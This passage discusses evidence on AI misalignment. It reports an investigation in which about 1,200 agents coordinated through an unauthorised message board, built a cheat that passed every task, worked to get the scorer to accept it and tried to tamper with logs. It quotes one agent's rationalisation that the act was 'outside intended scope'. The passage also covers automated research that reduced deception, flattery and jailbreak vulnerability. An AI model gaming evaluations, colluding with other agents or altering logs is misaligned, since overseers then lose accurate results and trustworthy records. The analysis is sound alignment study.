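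Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

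At least one agent had recognised that its developers did not want this. Großmann quotes its reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. So a model can accurately understand the intended behaviour and still not follow it. This weakens the hope that alignment will be easy because language models already understand what people want.

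The incident is strong evidence that good behaviour isn't guaranteed in capable agents, but it can't be used to estimate how often such agents misbehave. The 1,200 agents read one another's messages, so they were far from being 1,200 independent tests. Reduced safeguards and impossible tasks may also have made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary use.

The investigation didn't establish which part of the training caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models, search the training data for similar incidents, and retrain models with parts of the data removed. Retraining would be the most informative. If agents trained without rewarded cheating no longer attacked other systems, that would be good evidence that the cheating had taught them a broader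 rule.

### Failures that developers caught

Internal tests led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use the model. If Arvan were right that no test can reliably reveal misalignment, one might instead expect developers to find it only after it had caused harm, which is roughly what happened with Hugging Face. Großmann also points out that METR and OpenAI define misalignment by whether behaviour is unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended, so a tester can find it without waiting for damage.

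Developers can also reduce some failures once they know about them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to correct ten known problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to prompts that get around safeguards. The systems could measure their progress on public benchmarks and had to largely preserve the model's general abilities, and they reduced all ten problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the systems closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

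The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the systems had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the systems had practised on. This makes it unlikely that the methods had only taught the model the answers to particular tests, and is further evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the examples used to teach it. Giving the systems ideas from human researchers at the start didn't improve the results.

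The qualifier "well-characterized" in the title matters because the systems could only improve what a benchmark measured. Developers also cannot tell from successful corrections or cancelled releases how many failures they have missed. If they cancelled nine releases, they could have caught nine of ten misaligned models or nine of a hundred.
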